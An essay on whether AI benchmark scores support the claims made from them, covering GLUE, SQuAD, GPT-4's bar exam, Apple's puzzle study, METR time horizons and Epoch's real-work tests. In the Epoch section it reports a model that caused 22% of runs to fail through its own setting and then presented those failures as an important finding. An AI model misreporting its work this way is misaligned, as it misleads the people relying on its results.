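GLUE, a benchmark released in 2018, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, so someone who hears that a program has a high GLUE score will probably conclude that it understands language. Whether the score justifies that conclusion is a question of construct validity, a concept psychologists developed for tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity for AI as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the ability in question.

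A benchmark score can support some claims and not others. A high score on school mathematics problems may be good evidence that a program can solve such problems, weaker evidence that it is good at mathematics, and very weak evidence that it can reason about a contract. To check whether a test measures reading ability, researchers can ask whether its questions cover the main things that reading involves, whether scores predict how well programs handle real documents, and whether scores correlate more with other reading tests than with tests of something else. The last check is difficult for language models because their scores on most benchmarks are correlated.

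### What a language understanding score covers

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues examined GLUE, its harder successor SuperGLUE, and the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

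GLUE's makers sensibly aimed to test whether a program could apply what it had learned to several tasks. A person who knows a language can use it for any task that involves it, whereas most programs of the time could do only one. But the makers chose the tasks by informally asking colleagues for suggestions. They received 30, then dropped those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. Raji and colleagues count two tasks about single sentences, two about whether sentences are similar and four about whether one sentence follows from another. All were in English, and none tested what speakers imply without saying it.

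In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues object that success on a collection of tasks like this shows only that a program can do those tasks. They argue that no fixed set of data can measure general ability, and that researchers should build benchmarks for specific, practical tasks.

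Every exam judges a wider ability from a limited number of questions, so a benchmark's limited size is not a decisive objection. A stronger objection is that GLUE's makers chose tasks that were convenient, and success on such a collection gives little reason to expect success on other tasks. Microsoft's claim was also misleading about DeBERTa itself, because its developers had to train it separately for each task. But the claim was a fairly good indication of where the field was going, since later language models could do many tasks without this separate training.

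### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how common such problems are, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these down using keywords and a language model, and 29 experts then reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Reasoning was one of the most common subjects, at 18.5%.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of papers |
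|---|---|
| A definition of the ability being measured | 78% |
| Some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Error margins or statistical tests when comparing results | 16% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even a definition may not make clear what a benchmark measures. Of the 78% of papers that gave one, only 52% used a definition that experts widely accept, or about 41% of all the papers. If two benchmarks both claim to measure reasoning but define it differently, a reader who knows only their names can't tell what either score means.

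Researchers' choice of questions can also limit what can be inferred from a score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how well it will handle large numbers. An observer would be unlikely to worry about this with a person, who could use a calculator.

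Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of how well models solve such problems, although scores probably rose partly because models had seen similar questions in training. They are more cautious about treating a score as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

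The percentages describe what researchers wrote in their papers, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argue that it is. Classifying the papers also took judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The review includes counts of how researchers build benchmarks, but no data on what readers conclude from the scores. The best evidence of readers' conclusions is a handful of well-known cases, which people remember because the conclusions were striking. People rarely write about a reader who drew a modest conclusion from a score, so the cases can show how an inference went wrong or right, but not how often people make it.

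### Machines that "read better than humans"

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains more than 100,000 questions that online workers wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the original version, every answer is a string of words in the paragraph, so a program only has to mark where the answer begins and ends. SQuAD's makers called it a reading comprehension dataset.

In January 2018 a Microsoft system matched the expected answer exactly on 82.65% of the questions and an Alibaba system on 82.44%, compared with 82.30% for people. Alibaba suggested that the technology could gradually take on customer service and patients' medical questions, but a Microsoft research manager said that people were still much better at grasping the complexity and nuance of language. Newsweek's headline was "Robots can now read better than humans, putting millions of jobs at risk".

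The human score understated how well people understood the paragraphs. SQuAD's makers calculated it by comparing one worker's answer with other workers' answers. If one person marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", the answer counted as wrong, although both had understood the text. On a second measure, which gave partial credit for overlapping words, people were still ahead, by about 91% to 89%.

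*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) also gave evidence that programs could do well on SQuAD without reading as people do. Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to each paragraph. One question asked for the name of a quarterback in a particular Super Bowl. A system that had answered correctly changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" after they added a sentence about a quarterback of that name in an invented "Champ Bowl". The average score of sixteen earlier systems fell from 75% to 36%. The added sentences misled people too, but much less often.

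In June 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang's *Know What You Don't Know* introduced a new version of SQuAD. It included more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph did not answer, and programs had to recognise these as unanswerable. A strong system that scored 86% on the old version scored 66% on the new one. People who can read a paragraph can usually tell when it doesn't contain the answer, so readers of the January headlines would have assumed that the machines could too.

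By 2019, however, the best systems had also exceeded the human score on the new version. Newsweek's readers were wrong about the systems in the story, but machines that could do much more with a text came soon after. The forecast about jobs also depended on assumptions that no reading test could support, for example about how much of a job consists of finding answers in a paragraph.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

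In March 2023, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The American exam combines multiple-choice questions with essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the bottom 10%. A Forbes headline announced that GPT-4 "Beats 90% Of Lawyers Trying To Pass The Bar", calling the test-takers lawyers before they had passed the exam.

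A model's percentile depends on the group it is compared with. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that GPT-4's 90th-percentile figure matched results from February sittings in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score well below other candidates. Martínez estimated where the same score would fall in other groups.

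| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates in Illinois | below the 69th percentile | about the 48th |
| First-time candidates | about the 62nd percentile | about the 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about the 48th percentile | about the 15th |

The last row comes closest to a comparison with lawyers, and in it GPT-4 ranks slightly below the middle. GPT-4 did much worse on the essays than overall, and writing is a larger part of most lawyers' work than answering multiple-choice questions. The essay scores are uncertain, because the people who marked GPT-4's essays were not trained bar examiners following the official guidelines.

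After Martínez's correction, GPT-4's score was still above the pass mark in every state that used this version of the exam, and the improvement over GPT-3.5 was real. But even an accurate percentile would not have shown that GPT-4 had a lawyer's other abilities. People who pass have usually spent three years at law school, where they learned to find cases and check that they exist. The exam doesn't test these skills because examiners can assume that candidates have them.

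These abilities were less reliable in a language model. Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools combined language models with legal databases, yet they gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of the test questions. A lawyer would have been wrong to rely on the exam result and skip checking the citations.

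Lawyers who expected GPT-4 to be useful at work had better grounds. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. With GPT-4, students worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. The exam result was therefore a reasonable sign that GPT-4 could help with legal work, but not a good reason to let it do the work alone.

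### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 readers drew the opposite kind of conclusion from a failure. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes

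2ⁿ − 1 moves.

Three disks therefore take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The models had to write out every move.

Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but above a certain size both failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less before answering, although they had room to write more. The models failed at about the same point even when given the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers suggested that current methods might face fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning, though they acknowledged that their puzzles covered only a narrow slice of reasoning.

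Many readers took the paper's results and title as proof that language models cannot reason. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of these models, titled his article "A knockout blow for LLMs?" but wrote that he still expected them to be useful for coding, brainstorming and writing.

Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude and listed the model as an author. The reply pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, have no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. It also argued that the largest Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models to write out, and that models could write a short program to produce the moves. Lawsen later said that he had meant the paper partly as a joke and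 that it contained mistakes.

By a rough calculation, the length limit explains only some of the failures. The models could write about 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text). If each move takes ten tokens, the 8,191 moves needed for 13 disks would not fit. But a solution for ten disks needs only about 10,000 tokens, and models were already failing at that size.

Small slips could explain some of these earlier failures. Suppose that a model makes each move correctly with a probability of 99.9% and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing the whole puzzle is then

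8 disks: 0.999²⁵⁵ = 77%

10 disks: 0.999¹⁰²³ = 36%

12 disks: 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁵ = 2%.

Accuracy would collapse even though the model was equally good at every move. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, and nobody would conclude that they couldn't reason.

Slips do not fully explain the failures either, because one model nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a solvable river crossing that takes only 11. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated some of the tests for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models still had trouble with about eight disks, even when they could work in smaller steps, but they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers once all the puzzles were solvable. The Apple researchers had found a real weakness, but part of their evidence was faulty, and the broad conclusion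 that many readers drew did not follow.

De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, drew a similarly broad conclusion from even simpler problems. They gave four models a key that replaced digits and signs with words, then asked them to solve a sum. In one case, the sum 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". OpenAI's o1 sometimes answered the question instead of adding the numbers. The researchers concluded that their results undermine the tendency to credit language models with reasoning.

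Two of the four models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, recognised every time that they had to do a sum. Only the two sold as reasoning models missed it. When the disguised sum did not look like a question or request, all the models tried to do it about 99% of the time. If a student fell for the trick and wrote "Paris", her teacher would not conclude that she couldn't add or reason.

Later results in mathematics have contradicted the broad version of the claim. In July 2025, six weeks after Apple's paper, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model that scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and had already helped to solve long-open problems. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can explore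 an unfamiliar environment and work out what to do there.

Anyone who concluded from language models' failures at the Tower of Hanoi that they would never do serious mathematics was badly wrong. Brooks could still refuse to call what the models do reasoning, because his objection is about how they work. But readers who expected a machine that fails at a children's puzzle to fail at research too were judging difficulty by what people find hard, much as participants did when they lost confidence in ChatGPT after it got something easy wrong.

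### METR's time horizons

Percentages mean little to people who don't know the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, therefore expresses results in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers find it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the model's time horizon and *p* its chance of success, the curve is

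ln [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *β* × ln (*h* / *t*).

When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%. The number *β* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

METR reported in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months. The resulting chart became famous. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes enthusiasts who cited it as evidence that machines would soon do most of what skilled people can do, and executives who changed their companies' strategies. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that social media posts had extended the finding from software tasks to tasks in general, which the original paper had not done.

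Measuring a machine in hours almost invites such readings. A person who can do a five-hour programming job can normally also make coffee, use a website and work until lunch without supervision. In January 2026 one of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), listed the ways in which this picture misleads:

- A time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own. It measures the difficulty of a task, and models usually finish much faster than people.
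- It differs enormously between kinds of work. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer. For making coffee in the real world, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was about two minutes.
- It doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

The curve shows how much difference that last condition can make. Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 10 hours and succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so *β* = ln 4 / ln 5, or 0.86. At 98%, the odds are 49 to 1, which gives a task length *t* of about 6.5 minutes. A manager who heard "10 hours" would be unlikely to guess that the model might reach 98% reliability only on tasks a few minutes long. This calculation is only an illustration, because METR warns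 that it has too few tasks to measure such high reliability.

A model with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task at which it was estimated to succeed half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its figures with what a new employee or freelancer could do, because someone who already knows a project would finish the same task faster.

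The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely more difficult for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On this evidence, a doubled time horizon does not mean that a model has become "twice as good".

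The general trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a plausible range from under two hours to over 20. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later varied how the human times entered the calculation. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower individual time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Readers therefore had good reason to conclude that AI was improving very quickly at software tasks.

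Some informed readers of benchmark results have expected too little. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, more than double the previous record. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

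In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that time horizons were now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. This is close to Cotra's original forecast, though the change of tasks makes the figures hard to compare.

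The update also tested whether success on checkable tasks carries over to work that depends on judgement. Models were improving at such work too, but from a lower level. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, but have no such method for judging whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

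Other critics have compared the trend with work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an extrapolated time horizon of 26.7 hours, at 80% reliability, with OpenAI's data on how its own researchers use AI. The extrapolated horizon was 133 times as long as the one for OpenAI's internal work, which was therefore about 12 minutes. METR had not measured the 26.7-hour figure, which came from converting scores on another index. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone to complete. The comparison is better evidence against extrapolating from benchmarks to everyday research than against METR's measurements.

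### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI tried to avoid the gap between tests and real work by giving models some of its staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Employees marked the results against a list of everything they would expect from a colleague (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

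Hong and colleagues warn against reading this result as 65% of the way to replacing a researcher, because the models may have met the easier requirements and because staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher skilled enough to program the experiment would probably have noticed that the limit she set had caused the failures.

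Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, although the two had nearly the same score on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An employer comparing their benchmark scores would have had no reason to expect this 17-point gap.

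METR's update and Epoch's results, which appeared within days of each other, are compatible because they come from different kinds of tests, though people could easily cite them for opposite conclusions. METR's long time horizons come from tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Epoch's staff also judged whether a chart was clear, an idea was new or a report had picked out the main finding. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

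Epoch's result can also lead readers to underestimate the models. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, which is a useful comparison for a company that would otherwise hire one. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from its tests in October, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing that task made it more likely that every model would fail all the remaining tasks. Epoch now partly automates its chart-making, so a manager who read only that no model had met the standard could miss work that AI was already doing there.
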